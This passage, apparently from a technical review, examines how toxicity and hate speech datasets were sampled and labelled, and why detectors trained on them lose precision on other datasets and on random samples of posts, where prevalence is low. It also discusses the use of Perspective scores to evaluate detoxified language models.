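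The dataset also has an author bias. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users wrote 65 percent of its hateful tweets. One wrote 44 percent of the sexist tweets, and the other wrote 96 percent of the racist ones. The researchers calculated that a program could reach an average F1 score of 0.87 just by recognising these two users and labelling everyone else's tweets harmless.

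Arango and colleagues then tested two published classifiers while keeping each user's tweets entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The average F1 scores were 0.44 and 0.35, compared with 0.73 and 0.80 when the same users could appear in both. The higher scores are for three categories and the lower ones for two. In this test, one classifier caught 15 percent of the hateful tweets and the other caught 3.5 percent. The test is harsh, because putting the most prolific racist author in the training data leaves hardly any racist tweets to test on. Still, the classifiers' usual scores clearly depended heavily on recognising authors.

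As a remedy, Arango and colleagues allowed at most 250 tweets per user in each category and added hateful tweets from another dataset. One classifier trained on this mix caught 64 percent of the hateful tweets in a third Twitter dataset, up from 12.5 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 58 percent of the harmless tweets, up from 4 percent. They attribute the improved detection to the better spread of users. However, the new training data also had a larger share of hateful tweets (42 percent, up from 32 percent), which by itself would make a classifier flag more tweets.

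Davidson and colleagues built their 2017 dataset by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate words. Annotators labelled 6 percent of the 24,802 tweets hateful and another 77 percent offensive but not hateful. The toxic share is 83 percent if offensive tweets count as toxic and 6 percent if only hateful ones do.

Searching for tweets with a long, general list of hate words makes a dataset less likely to centre on a narrow topic, but it favours explicit wording. The search would miss "People like that should go back where they came from", which contains no hate word. The harmless tweets it collects are also unusual because they matched the list too, so a false positive rate measured on them is weak evidence of the rate on tweets about the weather or a delayed train.

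Keywords also determine which target groups a dataset covers. Wiegand and colleagues examined an older dataset with a focus on antisemitism and found that almost 80 percent of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. A classifier trained on this dataset may well learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

### Random samples with likely abuse added

Another approach is to start with random posts and add some that are probably toxic. For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, plain retweets and tweets that were not in English. They then took 70,000 at random and added 10,000 that had a strongly negative sentiment score and at least one word from two lists of offensive words. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet, and 11 percent of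 their judgments were "abusive", 7.5 percent "hateful", 22.5 percent "spam" and 59 percent "normal".

Founta and colleagues give a figure of about 4 percent for abusive and hateful tweets in the random sample, but this can't be a share of that sample. Over the whole dataset, 18.5 percent of judgments were abusive or hateful, equivalent to 14,800 of the 80,000 tweets. Even if every judgment on the 10,000 added tweets had been abusive or hateful, the other 4,800 would have to come from the 70,000 random tweets, or 6.9 percent of them. The 4 percent makes sense as a share of a comparison set of 10,000 random and 10,000 added tweets. If it was calculated that way, crowdworkers judged about 8 percent of random tweets abusive or hateful.

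The share of toxic tweets also differs widely between versions of the dataset. Wiegand and colleagues list 59,357 tweets, 14.1 percent of them abusive. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's version has 32,115 abusive or hateful tweets and 53,851 normal ones, so 37 percent are toxic, excluding spam. The dataset's creators told Rahman and colleagues about another 20,000 tweets collected after publication, which may explain part of the difference.

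This method mainly biases the dataset towards explicit wording. The added tweets all contain an offensive word, and by the estimate above they account for about 60 percent of all abusive and hateful judgments. Wiegand and colleagues found a word from their own lexicon of abusive words in 76 percent of the dataset's abusive tweets, compared with 44 percent in Waseem and Hovy's. The selection rule can't be the only reason for the high share, because it was 77 percent in a dataset of Wikipedia comments whose creators used no word list. Explicit abuse may be more common, or annotators may notice it more easily. In either case, a classifier that mostly recognises swearing will do well on such data. Wiegand argues in *Implicitly abusive language* that existing datasets make it difficult for classifiers to learn to detect abuse that contains no abusive words.

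Researchers who oversample abusive posts can still estimate how common abuse is if they record how they sampled. For *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019), researchers drew 500 tweets that automatic tools had marked as likely abuse and 500 from the rest, and kept weights that let them adjust their results to the proportions on Twitter. An analyst can similarly reweight results from the strata of RealToxicityPrompts to a natural mix.

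### Comments by blocked users

Wikipedia editors discuss articles and each other's work on talk pages, and moderators can block users who make personal attacks. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used these blocks to find attacks without a word list. They took 37,611 random comments and 78,126 that blocked users had written around the time of a block, and had at least ten people label each one. Attacks made up 0.9 percent of the random comments, 16.9 percent of the blocked users' comments and 11.7 percent of the whole set. Researchers call the collection Wikipedia Detox.

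About 97 percent of the attacks in the dataset come from the comments of users whom moderators had blocked. Wulczyn and colleagues ran a classifier on all Wikipedia comments from 2015 and estimated that moderators warned or blocked the author within a week after only 18 percent of attacks. Nearly 80 percent of attacks came from users who made fewer than five that year, but the chance of a block rose with the number of attacks. The dataset therefore probably over-represents repeat offenders relative to people who attack only once.

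The random comments are a natural sample, so they give a direct estimate of prevalence. But they include only about 340 attacks, which is few for studying different kinds of abuse.

The harmless comments are also biased. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko studied this bias in a version of the dataset with about 160,000 comments labelled for toxicity. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They tried 10 to 30 topics and chose 20 because the words within each topic then fitted together best. They assigned every comment to its most likely topic, then sorted the topics into three groups based on each topic's top ten words.

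The topic model sorted the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. Two were general and covered 26 percent of comments. Seven involved swearing, personal attacks or identity groups and covered 20 percent. The other eleven were about tasks in running Wikipedia, such as editing, citing sources and deleting images. They covered 54 percent of all comments, including 58 percent of the harmless ones but only 18 percent of the toxic ones. When the researchers applied the same model to normal tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset, only 21 percent fell into the Wikipedia topics.

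A classifier can therefore learn that talk about citations and page edits is harmless without learning much about harmless conversation elsewhere. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested this by removing Wikipedia-specific comments from the training data and running the classifier on tweets. The table shows the percentage of tweets in each class that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Tweets | All training comments | Without harmless Wikipedia-specific comments | Without any Wikipedia-specific comments |
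|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta and colleagues) | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Hateful (Founta and colleagues) | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Normal (Founta and colleagues) | 96 | 97 | 97 |

Removing the harmless ones improved every row, and the F1 score on Wikipedia itself stayed at 0.89. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute the improvement to the change in topics rather than to the toxic share of the training data, which the removal also increased. In separate tests, raising the toxic share alone made the classifier catch more toxic tweets but misjudge more normal ones, whereas here both kinds of error fell. The gains are small, and the classifier still missed 70 percent of sexist tweets.

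Removing all the Wikipedia-specific comments helped less, and made results worse on racist tweets, but it requires no labels. A team could therefore discard such comments before paying anyone to read them, which would have avoided more than half of the labelling in this dataset.

### Whole comment archives

Building a dataset from a platform's full archive doesn't require searching for posts. Civil Comments was a commenting service for news sites, and a dataset based on its archive has 1,804,874 comments. Razo and Kübler (2020) report in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* that about 8 percent of these are toxic, counting a comment as toxic if its annotator score is at least 0.5.

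An archive still reflects its platform and period. These comments are from 2015 to 2017, and Razo and Kübler found that 13.6 percent of those mentioning Trump are toxic. They also found it unclear how the posts had been collected, so the 8 percent may not be the platform's natural rate. It also isn't comparable with the 0.9 percent on Wikipedia, because that figure covers only personal attacks.

Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets that differed in both sampling method and text source, so either could have caused the differences they found. The size of the archive let Razo and Kübler vary the sampling method within a single source. They drew samples of 20,000 comments, some at random and some by searching for contentious topics such as immigration and feminism. They did this for Civil Comments and for a Wikipedia dataset that already included blocked users' comments.

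| Source | Sample | Toxic share | F1 score on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia | By topic | 6.2% | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 0.34 |
| Civil Comments | By topic | 9.3% | 0.29 |

Toxic comments were harder to detect in the topic samples from both sources, as Wiegand and colleagues would have predicted. But the gap between the two sources (0.32 for random samples) was much larger than the gaps between sampling methods (0.14 and 0.05). Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling. The difference between sources includes a difference in how annotators labelled the two datasets. The topic search even lowered the share of toxic comments on Wikipedia, so a search that finds abuse on one platform may not find it on another.

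### Pooling

Rahman and colleagues borrowed a method from research on search engines. To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to a query, but they can't read millions of them. So they use several different engines to select a pool of documents, and have people judge only those.

To find candidate tweets for a hate speech dataset, Rahman and colleagues collected a large random sample of tweets and trained five types of classifier on each of five older datasets, which gave 25 classifiers. They pooled every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold. They then drew tweets from the pool at random, because labelling only the highest-scoring ones had produced less varied hate speech. After they discarded inconsistent labels, the final dataset had 4,725 tweets, of which 14.1 percent were hateful. A few prolific users do not dominate the data,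 since only seven users had more than two of the 9,667 tweets labelled altogether, including pilot rounds.

The aim was to find hateful posts that a keyword search would miss. Rahman and colleagues measure success by relative coverage:

relative coverage = 100 × (hateful posts without a known hate word) / (hateful posts with one)

They describe relative coverage as the percentage of hateful posts that contain no known hate word, but the formula divides the number of these posts by the number that do contain one. If 80 of 100 hateful posts contain a listed word and 20 do not, relative coverage is 25 percent, not 20. Their own dataset has a relative coverage of 14.6 percent, so 12.7 percent of its hateful tweets have no listed word. For Founta and colleagues' dataset, the corresponding figures are 10.4 and 9.4 percent.

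In absolute numbers, however, the much larger dataset by Founta and colleagues has more hateful tweets without a listed word, with about 430 compared with about 85 in the pooled dataset, as calculated from the percentages. Pooling is more efficient, yielding about 18 such tweets per 1,000 labelled instead of 5.

Rahman and colleagues give the datasets by Waseem and Hovy and by Davidson and colleagues a relative coverage of zero. They reason that a dataset restricted to posts with listed words can't contain hateful posts without them. This holds only if the creators searched for words on the same list that is used to measure coverage. Waseem and Hovy searched for their own 17 terms, and 56 percent of the abusive tweets in their dataset contain no abusive word from Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon. That would be a relative coverage of about 125 percent. The lexicons differ, so the figures are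 not directly comparable, but zero is almost certainly too low.

Relative coverage also can't show how much a dataset still misses, because nobody knows what share of hateful posts on Twitter contain none of the listed words. Pooling misses some hateful posts too, because it only finds those similar enough to hate speech in the older datasets for at least one classifier to pick them out. It therefore inherits some of those datasets' biases.

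The extra variety made the test harder. The best of three classifiers caught 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a hate word, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few tweets.

Rahman and colleagues also tried active learning, which does not depend on older datasets. A classifier starts with a few labelled posts, picks the posts it scores as most likely to be hateful, and learns from each new label. This method found about 80 percent of the hateful tweets after people had labelled half of the pooled dataset. However, it searched only tweets that pooling had already selected, so the test does not show how well it would work without pooling.

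### The datasets side by side

The table compares the six datasets. Their toxic shares are not directly comparable, because each team defined toxicity in its own way.

| Dataset | Platform | Selection | Size | Toxic share | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | Keyword search | 16,914 | About 32% racist or sexist | Topic, author, target group |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | Keyword search | 24,802 | 6% hateful, 77% offensive | Explicit wording |
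| Founta and colleagues | Twitter | Random, plus likely abuse | 80,000 | 18.5% of judgments | Explicit wording |
| Wikipedia Detox (Wulczyn and colleagues) | Wikipedia talk pages | Random, plus blocked users | 115,737 | 11.7% (0.9% in the random part) | Authors whom moderators caught, Wikipedia topics |
| Civil Comments | News comment sections | Archive | 1,804,874 | About 8% | Topics of one platform and period |
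| Rahman and colleagues | Twitter | Pooling | 4,725 | 14.1% hateful | Biases of older datasets |

Researchers disagree about which properties make a dataset good for training. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, report that some studies credit a larger share of abusive posts, while Wiegand and colleagues credit explicit abuse and less biased sampling. The evidence comes from testing trained models on other datasets, where their scores often drop sharply.

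Newer work still uses much the same methods. In their 2025 review, Shahi and Majchrzak found that Twitter was still the main source, largely because its data had been easy to get before it became X. Researchers typically collected tweets by keyword, hashtag or location. A few sampled by day or had volunteers act out conversations offline. HateDay was drawn at random from a single day's tweets rather than by keyword. Many of the reviewed datasets focus on a particular event or controversy, such as the Charlie Hebdo attack or the arrival of refugees, so their vocabulary may date quickly.

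## How detectors perform on other datasets and on random samples of posts

A detector's published score usually comes from posts held back from its training dataset. Those posts share the training data's platform, period, search terms and annotators, so the score is weak evidence of how the detector performs elsewhere. For a harder test, researchers can run the detector on a different dataset, which they call cross-dataset testing, or on a random sample of a platform's posts that they have labelled. Scores are much lower on both tests, though part of the drop is arithmetic and would occur even if a detector worked equally well everywhere.

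### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Most cross-dataset studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck trained BERT, a standard model for classifying text at the time, on each of four datasets and tested it on the others (*Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). Yin and Zubiaga report that macro F1 dropped by 2 to 30 points as a result. All four datasets came from Twitter, so a change of platform can't explain the drops. Two of the datasets transferred well to each other, probably because their creators used similar search terms.

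Earlier types of model did no better. According to Yin and Zubiaga, a 2018 study by Gröndahl and others found drops of more than 30 points for two neural networks. Arango and colleagues found drops of around 30 points when they tested two classifiers, both trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, on a dataset about immigrants and women. Flaws in the original evaluations had also inflated the starting scores. One classifier's developers had extracted features from the training and test data together, and the other's had duplicated tweets from the rarer classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets.

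In *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) trained four models on nine English datasets. According to the summary in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024), the labels "toxic" and "offensive" transferred across datasets more easily than "hate speech". This is probably because people swear in much the same way everywhere, while hate speech depends on which groups a community attacks and how.

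Swearing also causes false alarms. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko looked separately at tweets that their topic model assigned to an explicitly offensive topic. Their classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, correctly labelled all of the abusive tweets in this topic, but only 26 percent of the normal ones. Only 0.1 percent of normal tweets fell into this topic, so these errors hardly affected the overall accuracy. They would matter more on a gaming forum where friends often swear at each other.

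Swamy and colleagues concluded that a larger share of abusive posts in the training data helps a detector generalise, and that adding harmless posts to match their real-world share may hurt. This may depend on the test set. Detectors trained on more abusive posts tend to flag more, which helps on a mostly toxic test set like the one from Davidson and colleagues. But on a platform where 1 percent of posts are toxic, most of the extra flags would be false alarms.

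### Why a drop in score is hard to interpret

A cross-dataset test usually changes the text, the prevalence of toxicity and its definition at once, so a drop in performance alone doesn't show which change caused it.

Prevalence alone can change a detector's score. A detector with the forum scorer's error rates (80 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate) would score a macro F1 of 0.88 on a dataset with the same share of toxic posts as Waseem and Hovy's, 32 percent. It would score 0.77 if the share were 83 percent, as in Davidson and colleagues' dataset. This 12-point drop is well within the range that Swamy and colleagues observed, even though the detector is no worse at recognising either toxic or non-toxic posts.

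Researchers can remove this effect by resampling, but few studies do. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) examines whether detectors trained on hate against some groups recognise hate against others, and it resamples every dataset to 30 percent hate before comparing them.

Definitions are harder to match across datasets. Yin and Zubiaga describe a comparison of the average wording of each class in several datasets, in which Davidson and colleagues' "hate speech" differed greatly from Waseem and Hovy's "racism" and "sexism". The right label can also depend on where the writer lives. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a short form of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan but a slur in Britain.

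### Brand safety

Advertisers define harmful text in terms of brand safety, which means keeping their advertisements away from content that could embarrass them. This includes hate speech and obscenity, but also crime, illegal drugs and spam. A calm post about where to buy cocaine is not toxic by Jigsaw's definition, but few companies would want their advertisement beside it.

Korotkova and Chung (2023), in *Beyond Toxic*, tested whether toxicity datasets are good enough for brand safety. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia comments, Civil Comments and Davidson and colleagues' tweets, first separately and then together. They tested it on other toxicity datasets and on 37,352 English captions from videos on a social media platform, which annotators had labelled for brand safety.

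| Training data | F1 on Surge (toxicity in social media comments) | F1 on all captions | F1 on hate speech and obscenity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Civil Comments | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| All three | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

All the trained models have lower F1 scores on the captions than a program that flagged every caption would. Between 17 and 21 percent of the captions are unsafe, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses, so such a program would have an F1 score of at least 0.30.

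For the test in the last column, Korotkova and Chung kept the safe captions but dropped every unsafe category except hate speech and obscenity. This removes most of the definition shift, but the scores hardly improved, so the captions themselves must be part of the problem. Many are strings of hashtags, such as one that the annotators marked unsafe because it tagged a video as racist and homophobic. The test probably understates the definition's effect, though, because dropping unsafe captions also lowers prevalence, which reduces precision and F1.

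### Precision when toxic posts are rare

Precision follows from the earlier formula for the flagged share, by dividing the correct flags by all flags:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to the detector from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent.

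| Prevalence | Correct flags per 10,000 posts | False alarms per 10,000 posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 0.7% | 56 | 497 | 10% |
| 0.16% | 13 | 499 | 2.5% |

The effect is easier to see in odds:

odds that a flagged post is toxic = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

The detector determines only the first factor, which is 16 here. The second factor depends on prevalence and is about 60 times smaller at 0.7 percent (0.007) than at 30 percent (0.43). For half of its flags to be correct at 0.7 percent prevalence, any detector with the same sensitivity would need a false positive rate of about 0.56 percent.

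Precision also depends on the threshold, so researchers who work with rare posts often report average precision. They lower the threshold step by step, note the precision at each level of sensitivity, and take the average. Average precision is 100 percent for a perfect detector and about equal to the prevalence for one that scores posts at random, so the same figure can be poor on one dataset and impressive on another.

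### A random day of tweets

HateDay, the largest test of detectors on ordinary posts, drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day, covering eight languages and four countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful. The share of toxic tweets would be higher, because toxicity covers more than hate speech.

They then tested publicly available detectors, whose average precision was 87.2 percent on functional tests, 40 percent on academic datasets and 9.4 percent on HateDay. Functional tests are sets of short constructed examples that check particular abilities, such as telling hateful from harmless uses of profanity. Perspective often did better than detectors trained by academic researchers.

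The error analysis found two main problems: detectors confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones, and the groups attacked in academic datasets differ from those attacked in ordinary tweets. The researchers concluded that public detectors make too many errors to remove posts automatically. Having moderators review flagged posts works better, but they would have to read a great many of them.

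A change of platform explains little of the gap between academic datasets and HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and found that 44 used only Twitter. The academic datasets and HateDay differ more in how researchers chose and labelled the tweets, and in how many were hateful.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

A smaller study of Nigerian Twitter makes it possible to separate prevalence from the other changes. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) used the same four annotators and guidelines for several samples, so the definition of hate did not change between them. One sample, used for training and testing, was collected with keyword searches and a classifier used to find likely hate, and about 28 percent of it was hateful. Another pooled the tweets that ten detectors had scored highest, and half of these were hateful.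 The third was a random sample of 30,000 tweets, of which 0.16 percent were hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues' best detector had an average precision of 83 percent on held-back tweets from the first sample, about 90 percent on the highest-scored tweets and 34 percent on the random ones. They say that evaluations on the usual kind of dataset overestimate real-world performance at least twofold, possibly because hate is rare.

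The results on the random sample can be checked against the average precision on samples with a higher share of hateful tweets. On the random sample, flagging 1 percent of tweets catches 60 percent of the hateful ones, and flagging 10 percent catches 76 percent, with false positive rates of about 0.9 and 9.9 percent. If 28 percent of the tweets were hateful and these rates stayed the same, precision would be 96 percent at the first threshold and 75 percent at the second. Precision normally falls as the threshold gets looser, but it can't fall below 28 percent, the precision from flagging everything. Average precision would therefore be between 76 and 93 percent, and the actual figure was 83 percent. For a sample that is half hateful, the range is 85 to 97 percent, and the actual figure was about 90 percent.

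So prevalence alone can account for the drop from 83 to 34 percent, although the tweets also differed in other ways. Hate should have been harder to find in the random sample, where 94 percent of the hateful tweets contained none of the search terms, compared with 7.5 percent in the keyword search. But the harmless tweets in the random sample were presumably easier to classify, since most had nothing to do with the groups or insults on the keyword list. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out. The check is also imprecise, because the random sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, of which the detector caught about 29 at a sensitivity of 60 percent.

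The calculation for HateDay is rougher. Tonneau and colleagues put the share of hate speech in English academic datasets at 31 percent. If the academic test data had the same share, random scoring would have an average precision of 31 percent, and the detectors' 40 percent would be only slightly better than chance. Their 9.4 percent on HateDay is more than 13 times the average precision of random scoring there.

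Under the odds formula, a threshold with a precision of 9.4 percent at a prevalence of 0.7 percent would have a precision of 87 percent at a prevalence of 31 percent. Its precision would be 40 percent if only about 4 percent of the academic data were hateful. These figures are only a rough guide, because average precision combines many thresholds and the hate share may be lower in other languages than in English. They suggest that the difference in prevalence could explain the whole gap between 40 and 9.4 percent, and that detectors may even separate hateful tweets from others better in a random sample than in academic data. Better separation is plausible because keyword searches collect harmless posts that look hateful, and academic datasets disagree about what hate speech is.

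The low figure still matters to a moderator, although the drop doesn't show that detectors stop working on ordinary posts. About 920,000 tweets a day appeared on Nigerian Twitter in 2023. At a prevalence of 0.16 percent, roughly 1,500 of them would be hateful. To catch 60 percent of the hateful tweets, moderators would have to read 9,200 tweets a day, about nine in ten of them not hateful. To catch 76 percent, they would have to read 92,000.

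### Failures that prevalence does not explain

Testing every detector on the same posts and labels removes the effect of prevalence from the comparison. Tonneau and colleagues trained one model, XLM-T, on four different datasets and also tested Perspective and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The table gives average precision in percent.

| Detector | Highest-scored tweets (50% hateful) | Random tweets (0.16% hateful) |
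|---|---|---|
| XLM-T trained on NaijaHate | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| XLM-T trained on hate against Fulani herdsmen | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| XLM-T trained on tweets about Nigerian protests and an election | 63.7 | 1.9 |
| XLM-T trained on US posts (HateXplain) | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 without training examples | 60.3 | 3.1 |

The model trained on US posts failed to transfer to Nigerian tweets. Its average precision was 84 percent on test data from its own dataset, but on the highest-scored Nigerian tweets it was about as good as random scoring. On the random tweets, it was far worse than the same model trained on Nigerian data.

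Some of its mistakes came from a common Hausa way to ask "How are you?", which contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur in American English. The model gave tweets with this greeting very high scores. The model trained on hate against Fulani herdsmen did poorly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny, which is the same mismatch in target groups that appeared in HateDay.

Offensive tweets cause many of the false positives in hate speech detection, partly because they far outnumber hateful ones. In the random Nigerian sample, 1.6 percent of tweets were offensive but not hateful, ten times the share that were hateful. A detector that caught 80 percent of hateful tweets, wrongly flagged half of the offensive ones and never flagged a neutral tweet would have a precision of only 14 percent for hate. If the definition also covered offensive tweets, all of its flags would be correct. Such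 a detector may therefore be useful to a platform that wants to remove all abusive posts, but would not be useful to one that bans only hate speech.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed stable across the three samples, but their scores did not, and the gaps between them grew. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, had an average precision of 68 percent on the held-back tweets, compared with 83 percent for the best model. On the random tweets, HateBERT had 8 percent and the best model had 34 percent. A team that chose by results on the held-back tweets would have picked a good model, but might have settled for HateBERT if it was cheaper, without realising how much worse it would be in practice.

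Perspective's result also fits the pattern in HateDay. On the random tweets, it did slightly better than the three models trained on other researchers' datasets, but its lead over the best of them was well within the margin of error.

### Detectors designed to work across platforms

Some researchers have tried to make detectors ignore features peculiar to one platform. In *PEACE*, Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) assume that hateful posts on any platform tend to be negative and aggressive. Their detector, also called PEACE, uses one model already trained to recognise sentiment and another trained to recognise aggression to score how important each word is to the post's tone. It then uses these scores to adjust its representation of the text before deciding whether the post is hateful.

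CATCH, from the 2024 paper by Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, is based on the observation that the groups people attack differ between platforms. It splits its representation of a post into two parts, and learns to predict the targeted group from the first, predict whether the post is hateful from the second, and reconstruct the post from both. It uses only the second part to decide the label. Training it requires data that records whom each hateful post attacks, and many datasets lack this information.

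The researchers trained each detector on one platform's data and tested it on the others. PEACE did at least as well as every rival in 17 of 20 combinations of training and test platforms, and CATCH did so in 11 of 12. The reported gains are 3 to 6 points of macro F1 for PEACE and 3 to 5 for CATCH, depending on the platform. The next table shows their average results over all combinations.

| Study | Detector | Same platform | Other platforms |
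|---|---|---|---|
| PEACE | HateBERT | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| PEACE | PEACE | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CATCH | HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| CATCH | PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The gains are useful, but most of the loss remains. CATCH's score falls by 15 points on other platforms and HateBERT's by 28, but comparing only these drops overstates CATCH's advantage. More than half of the difference between them comes from CATCH's lower score on its own platform.

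The datasets in these tests also differ in their share of hateful posts, not just in platform. Both studies include posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, but 24 percent of the Gab posts are hateful in the dataset used for PEACE and 76 percent in the one used for CATCH. Across all the datasets, the share ranges from 20 to 76 percent, so neither study shows how the detectors would perform on a random sample of posts.

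In a smaller experiment that kept the platform and labelling rules the same, Sheth and colleagues trained PEACE on Facebook comments about migrants and tested it on comments about LGBTQ people, then did the reverse. Macro F1 was 0.78 and 0.72, close to the 0.78 PEACE scored when trained and tested on both topics. When they trained it on Reddit posts instead, it scored 0.54 on the Facebook comments. A new target group may therefore lower scores less than a new dataset does, at least for a detector designed to handle such changes.

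PEACE made more errors on offensive comments than on calls for violence. Many of the offensive comments were indirect, such as one asking why young male migrants weren't fighting for their own country, and contained little that the sentiment and aggression models could detect.

### Large language models

A large language model can classify posts without being trained on a toxicity dataset, so it should depend less on the quirks of any one dataset. Sheth and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few examples from each platform and asked it whether further posts were hateful. Its macro F1 ranged from 0.63 to 0.67. CATCH, which was trained without any posts from the platform it was tested on, ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. GPT-4's scores varied less but were no higher on average. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

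Larger models seem to generalise better to other datasets. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trains a classifier on numerical representations of posts produced by language models. Performance on other datasets rose with model size, by up to 20 percentage points. Gains on the training dataset's own test data were much smaller, at about 1 point in one comparison, so a team that looked only at that score could easily underestimate the benefit of a larger model.

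The training method also affects performance more on other datasets than on the original one. Training only a final classification layer, instead of adjusting the whole model, lowered scores by less than 2 points on the original dataset but by up to 7 on others.

Researchers still regarded transfer as an open problem in 2026. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes progress towards generalisable detectors as limited, and attributes this partly to researchers treating each dataset separately. It presents a language model trained to follow instructions for many hate speech tasks at once. The model was competitive with the best specialised detectors, often better, and could handle some tasks it had not been trained on. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) extends cross-dataset testing to 14 languages, training a classifier on each and testing it on all the others.

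*PersonaHate* (2026) trains detectors on synthetic posts that a language model wrote in the voices of different invented people. The best of these detectors have F1 scores above 70 percent on three of four benchmarks, even though the benchmarks define hate differently. One detector scored 71 percent on HateXplain and 90 percent on HateBenchSet, so performance still depends heavily on the test data. None of the four benchmarks is a random sample of posts, so these scores are a poor guide to precision on an ordinary platform.

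## How toxicity scorers behave on text unlike online comments

Jigsaw trained Perspective on online comments, but researchers have used it on many other kinds of text. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models, 50 that used it to measure toxicity in public debate, and 29 that used it to filter training text for language models. A chatbot's reply or an old newspaper article can contain the same words as an abusive comment without being abusive, so a scorer's error rates on comments may not apply to these other texts.

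### Language model output

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of a language model's output, before and after they made the model less toxic. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three methods. The first removed pages with high Perspective scores from the training data. The second generated up to four outputs per prompt and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as safe, or the best of the four if none was. The third was PPLM, the steering method Gehman and colleagues had also tested. With all three combined, toxicity probability fell from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones.

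For the human ratings, the researchers chose 300 outputs from each version of the model. High Perspective scores had become rare, so they oversampled high-scoring outputs and later weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three people read each output with its prompt and judged whether it added to the toxicity already in the prompt. A human score of 0.1 means that about a tenth of the ratings were "toxic" or "very toxic".

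Average human and Perspective scores mostly rose and fell together across versions of the model, so Perspective was a good guide to which version was more toxic, at least when the versions differed a lot. Its high scores for individual outputs were much less reliable. People judged far fewer of the outputs scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than would be expected from the scores, and the gap grew as the researchers made the model less toxic. After the strongest detoxification measures, most of these high-scoring outputs were false positives.

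A change in the prevalence of toxic text can produce both results on its own. In an invented example, a scorer has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. If 5 percent of a model's outputs are toxic, the scorer flags about 5 percent of all outputs, and 81 percent of the flags are correct. If a better version of the model produces only 0.2 percent toxic outputs, the scorer flags 1.2 percent of all outputs, and 14 percent of the flags are correct. The scorer ranks the two versions correctly, but it would still flag 1 percent of outputs if the model never wrote anything toxic. For a similar reason, Welbl and colleagues doubt that further lowering very low automatic scores would make a model less toxic to human readers.

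Filtering also changed the kind of text that scored high. The strictest training filter removed every page that scored above 0.05, which left 22 percent of the pages. When the model trained on those pages produced outputs that still scored above 0.5, 30 percent of them contained the word "gay". Hartmann and colleagues point out that using one scorer both to filter the training data and to grade the resulting model is circular. If Perspective gives high scores to harmless pages about gay people, the filter removes those pages, and the model then gets a better score for avoiding the subject. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made the model worse at predicting text about minority ethnic groups and tweets in African-American English, and that the decline was larger than for comparable text.

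The standard protocol also adds error by stopping each output after 20 tokens. This can cut a word short, so "assistant" might become "ass" and get a high score. Perspective tended to agree better with the human ratings when outputs were longer and unfinished sentences were removed.

### A test with two dialects

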